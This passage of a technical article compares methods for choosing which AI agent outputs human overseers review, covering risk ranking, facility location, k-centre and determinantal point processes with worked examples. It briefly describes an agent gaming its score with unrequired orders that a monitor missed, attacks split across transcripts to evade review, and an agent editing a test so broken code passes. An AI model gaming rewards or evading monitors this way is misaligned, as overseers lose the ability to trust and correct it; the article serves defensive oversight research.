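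In practice, the chance that an answer needs correction is unknown, so Mirrokni and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate it from a small language model's numerical representation of each question and answer. In each of 250 rounds, the classifier chose up to five of ten answers for review, and it learned only from answers it had already sent for review. Llama 3.3 70B produced the answers on four benchmarks, and an answer counted as needing correction if the benchmark marked it wrong. In a check of 200 answers, a human agreed with the benchmark on 96.5%.

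The main comparison was with Llama itself, which received each batch of ten and chose which of its own answers to send for correction.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers in the pool | Classifier: selected answers that were wrong | Llama: selected answers that were wrong | Classifier: wrong answers found | Llama: wrong answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.270 | 0.467 | 0.437 | 0.784 | 0.621 |
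| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.474 | 0.656 | 0.465 | 0.703 | 0.238 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.556 | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.223 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.460 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.644 | 0.306 |

The classifier found more of the wrong answers on every benchmark, partly because it sent more answers for review. On MMLU-Pro, it used almost all of the 1,250 available reviews, while Llama used about 600. Random selection found 40% of the wrong answers there, more than Llama did, because it used about 1,000 reviews. The share of selected answers that were wrong is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the classifier and Llama were close on MATH-500 and PopQA, but on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Llama did no better than chance at finding its own mistakes. This is a risk for companies that use one model both to produce outputs and to choose which ones to review.

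The classifier may do worse in real use. The experiment drew 2,500 answers, with repeats, from a fixed pool. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so each problem came up about five times on average, and the classifier could benefit from having already seen the verdict on the same answer. It also had plenty of wrong answers to learn from, whereas reviewers who find an average of 0.45 bad outputs in 50 reviews would give it very few.

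Mirrokni and colleagues also proved that their method keeps the average share of needless reviews close to a chosen limit, whatever answers arrive and even if the scores are random. The guarantee does not limit how many errors go unreviewed, because nobody finds out whether the unreviewed answers are correct.

### Repeated faults and blind spots

Top-k selection scores each output separately, ignoring what reviewers have already read. Suppose the agent in the 100-output example handles passwords ten times in a day instead of twice, and one bug, present with a chance of 0.60, would make all ten fail. The top three outputs would all come from D. The expected number of failures among them is 1.8, but reviewers would learn nothing new from the second and third. In Pistillo and colleagues' hypothetical incident with 5,000 flags, outputs with the same fault could take up all the reviews if they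 scored highest.

A blind spot in the score does more damage. Suppose the monitor gives the two password outputs in the original pool a risk of 0.01, the same as routine edits, but scores the other groups correctly. The top three outputs then all come from C, with 0.15 expected failures instead of 1.25. That is still better than the 0.084 from a random draw. But a random draw occasionally includes a password output, while reviewers following this ranking would have to read all 38 outputs from B and C before they had any chance of reaching one. Their verdicts on those 38 wouldn't correct the score for the password outputs, either.

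Kezendirane's experiment shows a blind spot of this kind. In some scripted runs, the agent raised its score by completing extra orders that the task didn't require, which no prompt had mentioned as a trick. Gemini flagged none of the first five runs and none of 25 more, even with instructions to judge by the effect on the score. In the first five, its suspicion score was never above 0.10, although its written explanations usually described the extra orders correctly. Ranking by suspicion score would have put the runs near the bottom.

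Companies have few ways to know how often this happens in real traffic. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how many cases its monitors miss there.

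## Representing the whole pool with facility location

If overseers rank outputs by risk, they won't read a faulty one that the monitor gives a low score. Coverage methods choose outputs by similarity, so they don't depend on that score.

The best-known coverage score is *facility location*. It takes its name from the problem of opening a few warehouses so that every customer has a good one nearby. Here every output in the pool is a customer, and the outputs chosen for review are the warehouses. For a selection S, the score is

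F(S) = the sum, over every output i in the pool, of the largest s(i, j) for any j in S.

A selected output has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the highest possible score is n, the size of the pool. Dividing F(S) by n gives the average similarity between an output and its nearest reviewed output. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) calls the score the "k-means of submodular functions", after the popular clustering method, because it is widely applicable and needs only a table of similarities.

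*A brief note on submodular optimization* (Alexanderian, 2026) gives a small example with four customers, five possible sites, and a number for the value of each site to each customer.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Customer 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Customer 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
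| Customer 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

If sites 2, 4 and 5 open, each customer uses the best of the three, and the score is 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.65 + 0.75 = 3.00.

### Diminishing returns

A score for sets is *monotone* if adding an item never lowers it. It is *submodular* if an added item is worth less, or at least no more, the more the set already contains. Formally, if A is part of B and v is in neither, then

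F(A + v) − F(A) ≥ F(B + v) − F(B).

In the table, site 2 adds 1.85 if no other site is open. It adds 0.35 if site 4 is already open, and 0.15 if sites 4 and 5 are both open.

Facility location always has both properties. For any output i, let c be its similarity to the nearest selected output, or 0 if none has been selected. Selecting v raises i's contribution by s(i, v) − c if that is positive, and by 0 otherwise. The gain is never negative, so the score is monotone. As the selection grows, c never falls, so the gain from v never increases. Both properties hold for each output separately, so they also hold for the sum over all outputs.

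Bach (2013) notes in *Learning with Submodular Functions* that a sum of submodular functions with positive weights is also submodular, so a designer can weight outputs by risk without losing this property. The similarities must not be negative, but some common measures can produce negative values, which Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) replace with zero in *Coresets Before Score Sets*.

Diminishing returns don't hold when items are worth more together than separately. Bilmes gives the example of lemon, which is worth more to someone who also has tea. The same can be true of transcripts. If two agents split an attack between them, each transcript may look harmless alone and reveal the attack only when read with the other. Facility location adds no extra value for reviewing such a pair together.

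### Greedy selection

Finding the best set by trying them all is possible only for tiny problems. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 outputs from 100, and about 10¹⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 from 100,000. *Greedy selection* builds the set one output at a time:

1. Start with nothing selected, and set every output's best similarity to 0.
2. For each unselected output, calculate how much adding it would raise the score.
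3. Add the output with the largest gain, breaking ties at random.
4. Update every output's best similarity.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until k outputs are selected.

Greedy selection does not always find the best possible set. Suppose a pool has ten identical edits, ten identical tests and one mixed transcript. The mixed transcript has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the others, and each edit has a similarity of 0 to each test. The mixed transcript alone scores 20 × 0.6 + 1 = 13, while an edit or a test alone scores 10.6, so greedy selection takes the mixed transcript first. Adding an edit then brings the score to 17, but one edit and one test would have scored 20.6.

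Here greedy selection reached 83% of the best score. In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that it can never fall below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for any monotone submodular score that starts at zero. The proof is short. Let S* be the best set of k outputs and Sₜ the greedy selection after t picks. Because the score is monotone, adding all of S* to Sₜ gives a score of at least F(S*). Now add the k members of S* one at a time. By submodularity, none of them adds more than it would have added to Sₜ alone, and the next greedy pick adds at least as much as any of them would. Therefore

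F(S*) − F(Sₜ) ≤ k × [F(Sₜ₊₁) − F(Sₜ)].

So each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best score. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of F(S*), which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

The guarantee is better for small budgets, at 75% for two picks and 70% for three. Bilmes notes that no efficient algorithm can improve on 1 − 1/e in general unless P = NP. In practice, greedy selection usually does much better than its guarantee. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used facility location to choose AI benchmarks and compared greedy sets of three with the best possible sets of three. On all four collections of benchmark scores, the greedy sets reached at least 96% of the best score.

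A high percentage of the maximum score doesn't always show that a selection represents the pool well. If every two transcripts in a pool have a similarity of at least 0.7, perhaps because they all share the same long instructions, then any single transcript scores at least 70% of the maximum.

### Why rare groups come last

In the 100-output example, similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, so the first output selected from a group adds as many points as the group has members. Selecting a second output from the same group adds nothing.

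| Pick | Group | Gain | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, routine edits | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | B, writing tests | 30 | 90 |
| 3 | C, configuration changes | 8 | 98 |
| 4 | D, handling passwords | 2 | 100 |

With a budget of three, greedy selection takes one output each from groups A, B and C. This selection scores 98, the highest score any three outputs can reach, but it includes nothing from group D. Its expected number of failures is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.08, slightly below the 0.084 for a random draw and far below the 1.25 for ranking by true risk.

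The 63% guarantee therefore applies to the coverage score, not to the number of failures that reviewers find. Even a perfect score would not guarantee that they find a given number of failures, because the formula contains no information about which outputs are faulty.

With one more review, for a budget of four, facility location is certain to include an output from D, while a random draw of four has a 7.9% chance of including one. If a pool has a modest number of clearly separate groups and the budget exceeds that number, facility location will select an output from every group, including any that the monitor wrongly rates as safe.

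Outputs within a real group differ from one another, which tends to push rare groups further back in the selection order. Suppose the 60 routine edits come in two styles, 30 of each, and the similarity between styles is 0.8. The first edit now gains 30 + 30 × 0.8 = 54 points. After outputs from B and C are picked, an edit in the other style would gain 30 × 0.2 = 6 points, while a password output would still gain only 2. Group D therefore drops from fourth place to fifth because of a minor difference in style among harmless outputs.

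The effect grows with the size of the pool. A pick's gain is the number of outputs it brings closer, multiplied by how much closer it brings them. In a pool of 50 million, a pick from a group of 100 dangerous transcripts unlike anything else would gain 100 points, the same as a pick that brought 10 million ordinary transcripts closer by 0.00001 each.

The verdict on a reviewed output may not apply to the others in its group. If the two D outputs fail independently, each with probability 0.60, they deserve the same verdict only 52% of the time. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) studies *purity*, the share of a pool whose nearest labelled item has the same label. Calculating purity, unlike coverage, requires the labels of the whole pool, so overseers would have to review every output.

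### Computing cost

Facility location compares every output with every other, so a full table for n outputs has n² similarities. The roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag in a week would require 10 billion similarities, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. A table for 50 million transcripts would take about 10 petabytes.

The usual solution is to keep only each output's closest neighbours and treat all other similarities as zero. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (Bilmes, Bhatt and Das, 2026) kept about 2,000 similarities per image for a collection of 1.28 million images, which reduced the similarity table from 1.6 trillion entries to 2.6 billion.

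Yao and colleagues found that shortening the table can also improve the selection. With a full table, a single central item was at least slightly similar to almost everything, so the first few picks took nearly all the available score, leaving later picks little to add. They instead kept αn/k similarities for each item, where n is the pool size, k is the budget and α is a number the designer sets. With α = 1, a pool of 100,000 outputs and a budget of 50, that is 2,000 similarities per output. If α is too small, each pick represents only a handful of items, all candidates gain about the same, and the order becomes largely arbitrary. If α is too large, the first few picks again take nearly all the score. Yao and colleagues tuned α by checking which value best predicted known benchmark scores. To tune it this way, a review team would need some outputs with known verdicts.

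Two standard variants reduce the number of gains that greedy selection has to calculate. *Lazy greedy* uses the fact that an output's gain never rises as more outputs are selected. It keeps the old gains in a sorted list and recalculates only the one at the top. If that output stays at the top with its new gain, no other output can beat it, so the algorithm selects it without checking the rest. In the 100-output example, this takes 190 calculations for three picks instead of 297. The saving is modest here because the pool is full of duplicates. Alexanderian reports that the saving is often massive, and the 63% guarantee still holds.

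*Stochastic greedy* considers only a random sample of the outputs at each step. If the sample has (n/k) × ln(1/ε) outputs, the average score is at least 1 − 1/e − ε times the best possible score. For 100,000 outputs, a budget of 50 and ε = 0.01, each step considers about 9,200 outputs. The whole selection takes about 460,000 calculations instead of 5 million, and the guarantee falls from 63% to 62%.

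### How many reviews are enough?

A company can also choose the coverage it wants and ask how many reviews that would take, a problem Bilmes calls *submodular set cover*. To solve it, the company runs the same greedy algorithm until the score reaches the target. In the 100-output example, 90% coverage takes two reviews, 98% takes three and full coverage takes four. Even a 95% target would never require anyone to look at group D.

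Greedy selection may use more reviews than necessary. For full coverage, a bound by Wolsey limits the number to

(smallest possible number) × (1 + ln[n ÷ (n − score before the last pick)]).

In the example, the score before the last pick is 98, so the bound says greedy selection needs at most 1 + ln(100 ÷ 2), or about 4.9, times the minimum number of reviews. It actually uses four, which is the minimum. Running the algorithm past the budget shows what the next few reviews would add and which groups the current budget leaves out.

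If outputs take different amounts of time to review, it is natural to choose the output with the largest gain per hour. As with review value per hour, a short review can then leave too little time for a longer one that is worth more. The remedy is to compare the finished selection with the best single output that can be reviewed in the available time, and keep whichever scores higher. Smola cites a proof that this method reaches at least half of 1 − 1/e, or about 32%, of the best score possible in that time.

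Ignoring how much work each item takes can be worse than choosing at random. Smola tested this on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects of very different lengths, by running a few subjects and predicting a model's scores on the others. When the chosen subjects were limited to 1% of the questions, those chosen by gain per question explained 84% of the variation in the remaining scores. Random subjects explained 71%, and subjects chosen by gain without regard to length explained only 37%.

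### Minimising the largest gap instead

Facility location optimises the average similarity between outputs and their closest match in the selection, so it can leave a few outputs with nothing similar selected. *k-centre* selection instead chooses k outputs to minimise the largest distance from any output to its nearest selected output. Sener and Savarese (2017) used it in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* to choose which images people should label for training.

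The usual method, *farthest-first* selection, starts with any output and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything selected so far. After k selections, the largest gap between any output and its nearest selected output is at most twice the smallest possible with k selections. To see why, suppose the method's largest gap is R and the smallest possible is r. The k selected outputs and the farthest remaining one are all at least R apart. The best selection has only k outputs, so at least two of these k + 1 outputs have the same nearest output in it. Both are within r of that output, so they are at most 2r apart, and R can't be more than 2r.

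Farthest-first selection ignores group size. In the 100-output example, all groups are equally far apart, so the method takes each output from a new group and breaks ties at random. When it picks three outputs, one comes from group D about 21% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a random draw and 0% for facility location.

The disadvantage of farthest-first selection is that it favours outliers. Suppose the pool also contains three garbled transcripts that resemble nothing else, each at a distance of 1 from every other output, while the ordinary groups are 0.9 apart. Starting from a routine edit, farthest-first selection would choose garbled transcripts for its other two reviews. Under facility location, a garbled transcript adds only one point because it represents only itself. Axiotis and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling*, criticise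 farthest-first selection for this reason, arguing that it increases diversity but reduces relevance.

Sener and Savarese tried to reduce the effect of outliers by letting the algorithm leave a set number of them uncovered. That makes sense for training data, but in oversight an outlier could be the first sign of a new kind of failure. Whether to cover outliers depends on how many of them are worth a reviewer's time, which a company can find out by reading a few.

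K-centre has a weak record of representing the pool. Equilbey compared it with *k-medoids*, which minimises the average distance from each item to its nearest selected item, and so is equivalent to facility location when distance is 1 minus similarity. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, images were on average farther from a selected image with k-centre than with random sampling, because k-centre chose isolated images. Greedy k-medoids gave higher purity and accuracy than random sampling on both image collections tested.

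Sener and Savarese had justified k-centre by proving that the largest gap limits how much worse a trained model can do on the whole pool than on the labelled images. Equilbey found the limit too loose to be informative on either image collection, and found that a smaller gap did not reliably go with better results.

### Comparisons on real data

In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) compared three methods for selecting 5,000 of 17,328 claims while preparing to train an AI fact-checker. To measure coverage, they projected the claims onto a two-dimensional map, divided it into a 50 × 50 grid and counted the occupied cells that contained a selected claim. They defined outliers as the 5% of claims farthest from their neighbours. The k-means method groups the claims into clusters and selects the claim nearest the centre of each.

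| Method | Occupied cells covered | Outliers among selected claims | Time for the largest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 66.6% | 7.6% | 23.7 seconds |
| k-means | 68.3% | 7.0% | 103.2 seconds |
| Farthest-first | 56.6% | 12.5% | 0.1 seconds |

Farthest-first selection covered about ten percentage points less of the map than facility location and chose outliers at two and a half times the 5% rate expected from a random sample. It even did slightly worse on hard-to-cover claims, with 95% of claims within 0.667 of a selected claim, compared with 0.653 for facility location. K-means did slightly better than facility location on coverage and outliers but took over four times as long.

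All three methods worked within fixed quotas. Each source's quota was proportional to the square root of its size, which gave small sources a quota larger than their share of the claims. In the 100-output example, this rule would raise group D's share of the reviews from 2% to 8%. That would be enough to include one output from D with 12 reviews, but not with three.

Roy Dipta and colleagues also trained one fact-checker on claims selected by facility location and another on the same number of random claims. The facility-location version scored 86.3 against 84.8 on nine familiar benchmarks and 62.5 against 58.2 on CoverBench, a harder test with long evidence. On a third test it scored slightly lower, 77.0 against 77.4. They trained each version only once. The random claims also came from the whole pool without quotas, while the facility-location set included 464 extra claims chosen for their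 long evidence. This difference may explain part of the gain on CoverBench.

The conditions were also easier than in human review. The selection kept 29% of a pool from which near-duplicates had already been removed, so even fairly small groups had a good chance of inclusion. A review team that reads 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts selects only 0.05% of its pool.

Smola's study is closer to human review, where budgets are small. The task was to run an AI model on a few benchmarks and predict its scores on the rest, using correlations from earlier models as the measure of similarity. The results below are given as R², the share of the variation in the remaining scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average.

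| Collection | Benchmarks run | Facility location | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 1 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 5 | 0.919 | 0.890 |
| MTEB, 56 tasks | 1 | 0.659 | 0.502 |
| MTEB, 56 tasks | 5 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| BenchPress, 49 benchmarks | 1 | −0.033 | 0.028 |
| BenchPress, 49 benchmarks | 5 | 0.053 | 0.120 |

Across 11 collections and budgets of three, five and ten benchmarks, facility location was significantly better than random selection in 16 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. Its advantage was largest with a budget of three. No method significantly beat random selection on BenchPress, which had scores for only 83 models and was missing about two thirds of its entries. The estimated correlations were therefore too unreliable to show which benchmarks resembled each other. Facility location would fail in the same way on a pool of transcripts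 if the similarity measure were mostly noise.

The MMLU selections also show how facility location uses a limited number of picks. Of the five subjects it picked, professional psychology was the best match for 27 of the others, a "miscellaneous" category for 21 and elementary mathematics for 4. College mathematics and abstract algebra represented only themselves. A review team could likewise count how many unread outputs each reviewed output represents.

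The first version of Smola's paper, from May 2026, recommended a different score, *mutual information*, which measures how much the selected results reveal about the others. The revised paper withdraws that advice and recommends facility location. Mutual information's apparent advantage over another score, entropy, at small budgets came from the way ties were broken. All benchmarks tie on entropy for the first pick, and rounding errors had determined which one was selected. The advantage disappeared with a sensible tie-breaking rule.

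Smola also tested what happens when a new kind of benchmark appears after the selection. The algorithm chose five benchmarks with one group of related tasks held out, and then predicted that group. On MTEB, its choices did no better than random ones. Including the group in the pool to be represented, but still not letting the algorithm select from it, raised R² from 0.668 to 0.707.

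## Drawing varied sets with determinantal point processes

Facility location makes much the same selection every time it runs on the same pool, and with three reviews it never selects from group D. A *determinantal point process* (DPP) draws a set at random, making sets of similar outputs unlikely. Macchi introduced DPPs in 1975 to describe fermions, particles such as electrons that can't share a state. Kulesza and Taskar's *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (2012) is a long introduction for computer scientists that covers uses such as picking varied search results and summarising documents.

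### The determinant as a squared volume

To score a set, a DPP uses the square table of similarities between its members. The table has 1s on the diagonal, because every output has a similarity of 1 to itself. The determinant is a single number calculated from this table, and the probability of drawing a set S is proportional to it:

P(S) ∝ det(similarities within S).

For two outputs with similarity s, the determinant is 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s². A pair with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19, and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.99, so the second pair is about five times as likely to be drawn. Two identical outputs score 0 and are never drawn together.

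Geometry shows why the determinant is larger when outputs are less similar. Each output can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to their similarity, s. The two arrows form the sides of a parallelogram with an area of √(1 − s²), so the determinant, 1 − s², is the area squared. The arrows are 26° apart at a similarity of 0.9, which makes the parallelogram thin, and 84° apart at 0.1, which makes it nearly a square. With three arrows, the determinant is the squared volume of a slanted box, and the same idea extends to larger sets.

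For three outputs with pairwise similarities a, b and c, the determinant is 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c², as Kulesza and Taskar show in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012). If all three similarities are 0.5, the determinant is also 0.5. If they are all 0.9, it is 0.028, so a set of three near-copies scores much lower than a set of two.

The determinant also detects redundancy that isn't visible in any pair. For example, if an edit and a test have a similarity of 0, a mixed transcript exactly halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each. The determinant for all three is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because the mixed transcript's vector lies in the plane of the other two. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, note that measures based only on pairs may miss such relationships. Treating the mixed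 transcript as redundant can be a drawback in oversight, since the fault may lie in the combination, as when an agent edits a test so that its own broken code passes.

A DPP needs a *positive semidefinite* table of similarities, meaning one in which no set has a negative determinant. If the mixed transcript had a similarity of 0.8 to both the edit and the test, the determinant would be 1 − 0.64 − 0.64 = −0.28, and a probability can't be negative. Cosine similarities between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) always meet this requirement. Scores that a person or an AI model assigns pair by pair may not, although facility location could still use them.

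A cosine similarity s can also be negative. Because 1 − s² is the same for −0.9 as for 0.9, a DPP would treat near-opposites as near-copies. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing s with (1 + s) ÷ 2, which keeps the table valid and puts every similarity between 0 and 1.

### Drawing exactly k outputs

A plain DPP leaves the size of the set to chance. On the 100-output example it would draw 3.5 outputs on average, which is awkward for a team with time for three. Kulesza and Taskar (2011), in *k-DPPs*, therefore restrict the draw to sets of exactly k:

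P(S) = det(similarities within S) ÷ (sum of the determinants of all sets of size k).

In the example, similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. Any set with two outputs from the same group has a determinant of 0, and any set of three outputs from different groups has a determinant of 1, so the calculation only requires counting sets.

| Groups in the set | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 × 30 × 8 = 14,400 |
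| A, B, D | 60 × 30 × 2 = 3,600 |
| A, C, D | 60 × 8 × 2 = 960 |
| B, C, D | 30 × 8 × 2 = 480 |
| Total | 19,440 |

Of the 19,440 sets, 3,600 + 960 + 480 = 5,040 include a D output, so the chance of drawing a set with a D output is 25.9%, compared with 5.9% for a simple random draw. Reviewers would find 0.225 failures a day on average, compared with 0.084 with the simple random draw and 0.08 with facility location.

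With k = 4, every draw includes D, and k = 5 is impossible because any five outputs include two from the same group. The limit on k is the *rank* of the similarity table, which is the number of independent directions among the arrows. Embeddings of 400 numbers allow at most 400 outputs per draw, more than enough for 50 reviews, but a similarity measure based on a few category labels could allow too few. Adding a small positive number to each diagonal entry removes the limit, but draws will then occasionally include duplicates.

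A computer can't list every set in a large pool, so Kulesza and Taskar use a method that avoids it:

1. Split the similarity table of the whole pool into *eigenvectors*, which are independent patterns across the outputs, each with an *eigenvalue* that measures its strength.
2. Choose k eigenvectors at random, with a probability proportional to the product of their eigenvalues.
3. Draw one output, with a probability equal to the average of its squared entries in the chosen eigenvectors.
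4. Replace the eigenvectors with a set one smaller that covers the same patterns but has a zero entry for the output just drawn.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until k outputs are in the set.

In the example, each group has one eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is the size of the group: 60, 30, 8 or 2. Step 2 chooses three groups, and the remaining steps draw one output from each. *Efficient Sampling for k-Determinantal Point Processes* (Li, Jegelka and Sra, 2015) uses the same idea to speed up sampling from real pools. Li, Jegelka and Sra sort the pool into groups of similar outputs, represent each group by one output, draw k groups with a k-DPP that accounts for their sizes, and pick a random member of each. This method is accurate if the groups are tight and well separated.

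Splitting the full table takes a number of steps proportional to n³, or about 10¹⁵ for 100,000 outputs. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalent method that works from the embeddings and needs a table with only one row and one column for each number in an embedding. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers, that takes roughly 10¹¹ steps, about 10,000 times fewer, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the pool.

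That paper generates a pool of answers to one prompt and draws a k-DPP sample from it. On school mathematics problems, the k-DPP made the answers more varied, while the chance that at least one was correct stayed within 0.01 of the chance with the comparison methods. The embeddings separated correct from incorrect reasoning only weakly, so the answers reviewers receive can vary in ways unrelated to faults.

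People's sense of redundancy is somewhat related to the determinant. For their 2011 paper, Kulesza and Taskar showed paid workers five image-search results and two further candidates, and asked which candidate was less like the five. A mixture of k-DPPs, trained on such judgements, predicted the answers significantly better than a standard rule that adds results one at a time. But Kulesza and Taskar kept only the cases in which at least four of five workers agreed, which were about half. Even when one candidate was an exact copy of an image already shown, workers answered correctly only 80.8% of the time.

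### Giving risky outputs longer arrows

A DPP can take account of risk as well as variety. Each output gets a *quality* q(i), which sets the length of its arrow, and the probability becomes

P(S) ∝ (product of q(i)² for the outputs in S) × det(similarities within S).

A longer arrow gives more volume to every set that contains it. The term "quality" comes from uses such as summarisation, where it means how relevant a sentence is. In a review queue, the risk score can serve as the quality, so a high-quality output is one that is likely to be bad. *Multiple-criteria Based Active Learning with Fixed-size Determinantal Point Processes* (2021) is a precedent from *active learning*, the choice of which examples people should label for training. It uses quality to score how informative each label would be.

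If q² equals the true chance of failure in the 100-output example, each group's weight is its size times its failure chance, or its expected number of failures. The weights are 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 1.2 for D.

| Groups in the set | Total weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 |
| A, B, D | 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.432 |
| A, C, D | 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.288 |
| B, C, D | 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.288 |
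| Total | 1.152 |

A D output appears in 1.008 ÷ 1.152 = 87.5% of draws, and reviewers find 0.58 failures on average, well short of the 1.25 from ranking by true risk. The gap arises mainly because the k-DPP never draws both D outputs. Reviewers would learn nothing new from the second if one bug affects both, but they do lose information by skipping it if the two fail independently.

Whether the risk score goes in as q² or as q makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues use the score itself as the arrow's length, so it enters the probability squared. In the example, that would raise D's share of draws from 87.5% to 99.5%. They also offer a version with an explicit balance, θ, between 0 and 1:

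log P(S) = [θ ÷ (1 − θ)] × (sum of scores) + log det(similarities within S) + a constant.

With the true risks as scores, 38% of draws include a D output at θ = 0.5 and 98% do at θ = 0.9, but the mathematics doesn't determine which value of θ is right.

The draw also gives some protection when the monitor scores an output too low. If the monitor rates the password outputs at 0.01, the same as routine edits, D's weight falls from 1.2 to 0.02, and a D output appears in 10.4% of draws. That is worse than the 25.9% from ignoring risk altogether, but a strict ranking would leave both outputs unread until reviewers had finished groups B and C. An output with a score of 0 gets no protection, because an arrow with no length adds no volume, so a designer should set a minimum score above 0.

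### Searching for the most probable set

A team might prefer the single most probable set to a random draw. Finding that set is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so the usual approach is greedy selection, which adds one output at a time. The first pick is the output with the longest arrow. Adding another output multiplies the determinant by the squared height of its arrow above the space spanned by the arrows already chosen, so each later pick is the output whose arrow has the greatest height.

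Chen and colleagues found a way to update these heights after each pick instead of recalculating them. Choosing k outputs from a pool of n takes a number of steps proportional to k²n, or about 250 million for 50 reviews from 100,000 outputs. The method needs only the similarities between selected outputs and the rest of the pool, about 5 million numbers, whereas facility location with a full table needs 10 billion. In tests on up to 6,000 items, Chen's method ran about 100 times faster than lazy greedy and chose equally good sets.

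Greedy selection has a much weaker guarantee here than for facility location. The logarithm of the determinant is submodular, but *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (Han, Kambadur and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual 63% guarantee only when it is also monotone, which the paper ensures by requiring every eigenvalue to be above 1. The eigenvalues of a similarity table with 1s on the diagonal average exactly 1, so such a table cannot meet that condition. Without it, the paper proves only that the greedy determinant for k picks is at least 1/(k!)² of the best one. That fraction is 1/36 for three picks and too small to be useful for 50.

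Han and colleagues say that greedy sets are usually close to the best in practice. Kathuria and Deshpande (2016), in *On Sampling and Greedy MAP Inference of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*, improved greedy sets by swapping a selected item for an unselected one whenever the swap raised the determinant enough. The improvement was significant for larger sets.

Large differences in risk can make greedy selection choose near-copies over more varied outputs. Suppose it has picked a password transcript with risk q² = 0.60, and the next candidates are a near-copy with the same risk and a similarity of 0.9, and an unrelated configuration change with q² = 0.05. The near-copy multiplies the determinant by 0.60 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.114 and the configuration change by only 0.05, so greedy selection takes the near-copy. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* describes the same collapse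 onto near-copies of the best item and prevents it by reducing the differences between quality scores. Taking square roots of the risks would be enough here, because the near-copy would then score 0.147 and the configuration change 0.224.

### Difference within the set, or closeness to the pool

A set's determinant depends only on the outputs in that set. If the agent produced a thousand more routine edits, the determinant would stay the same, but the facility-location score would change because it measures how closely the set resembles the rest of the pool. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods for choosing training examples and notes that searching for the set with the largest determinant tends to pick examples at the edge of the pool.

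If we add three garbled transcripts to the 100-output pool, each with a similarity of 0 to everything else, facility location with three reviews and no risk scores picks none of them. Under the same conditions, a k-DPP includes at least one in 30% of draws, compared with 8.6% for simple random selection. Adding the transcripts also lowers D's share of k-DPP draws from 25.9% to 20.2%. Risk scores would help if the monitor could recognise garbled text as harmless.

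Group size still matters in a random draw, because a large group can form more sets than a small one. How far a k-DPP favours a rare group depends on how many groups there are. Suppose a pool contains 100,000 outputs in 50 equal groups that have nothing in common with each other, plus a rare group of two outputs. With 50 reviews, a k-DPP includes a rare output in 4.8% of draws, compared with 0.1% for simple random selection. If the same 100,000 outputs form 1,000 equal groups instead, the k-DPP also includes a rare output in only about 0.1% of draws. When there are far more groups than reviews, even a simple random draw rarely takes two outputs from the same group, so there is little repetition for the k-DPP to prevent. A company that reads 50 outputs from millions should not expect a k-DPP to find one-in-a-million faults without a good risk score.

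Small differences among harmless outputs can also use up reviews, as they do under facility location. If the 60 routine edits are split evenly between two styles with a similarity of 0.8, the k-DPP sometimes draws one edit of each style, and D's share of draws drops from 25.9% to 17.6%.

In an example from Kathuria and Deshpande, an image search for "jaguar" returns animals, cars and the car maker's logo. A k-DPP based only on the images may under-represent the logo because it resembles the animal in style. They propose fixing how many items come from each known category and running one DPP across all of them. The time for an exact draw grows with the pool size raised to the power of the number of categories plus four, so the method suits only small pools with few categories. Running a separate k-DPP in each category takes less computation, but can select the same fault several times if it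 occurs in several categories.

### Repeatability and inclusion probabilities

Repeated k-DPP draws select different outputs but are consistently diverse, while simple random draws differ greatly in diversity. In the 100-output example, every k-DPP draw includes three different groups, but only 12% of simple random draws do. *Large-data determinantal clustering* (2021) compared 1,000 draws from each of two simulated datasets and found that the DPP sets were consistently diverse, while the simple random sets ranged from highly to poorly diverse.

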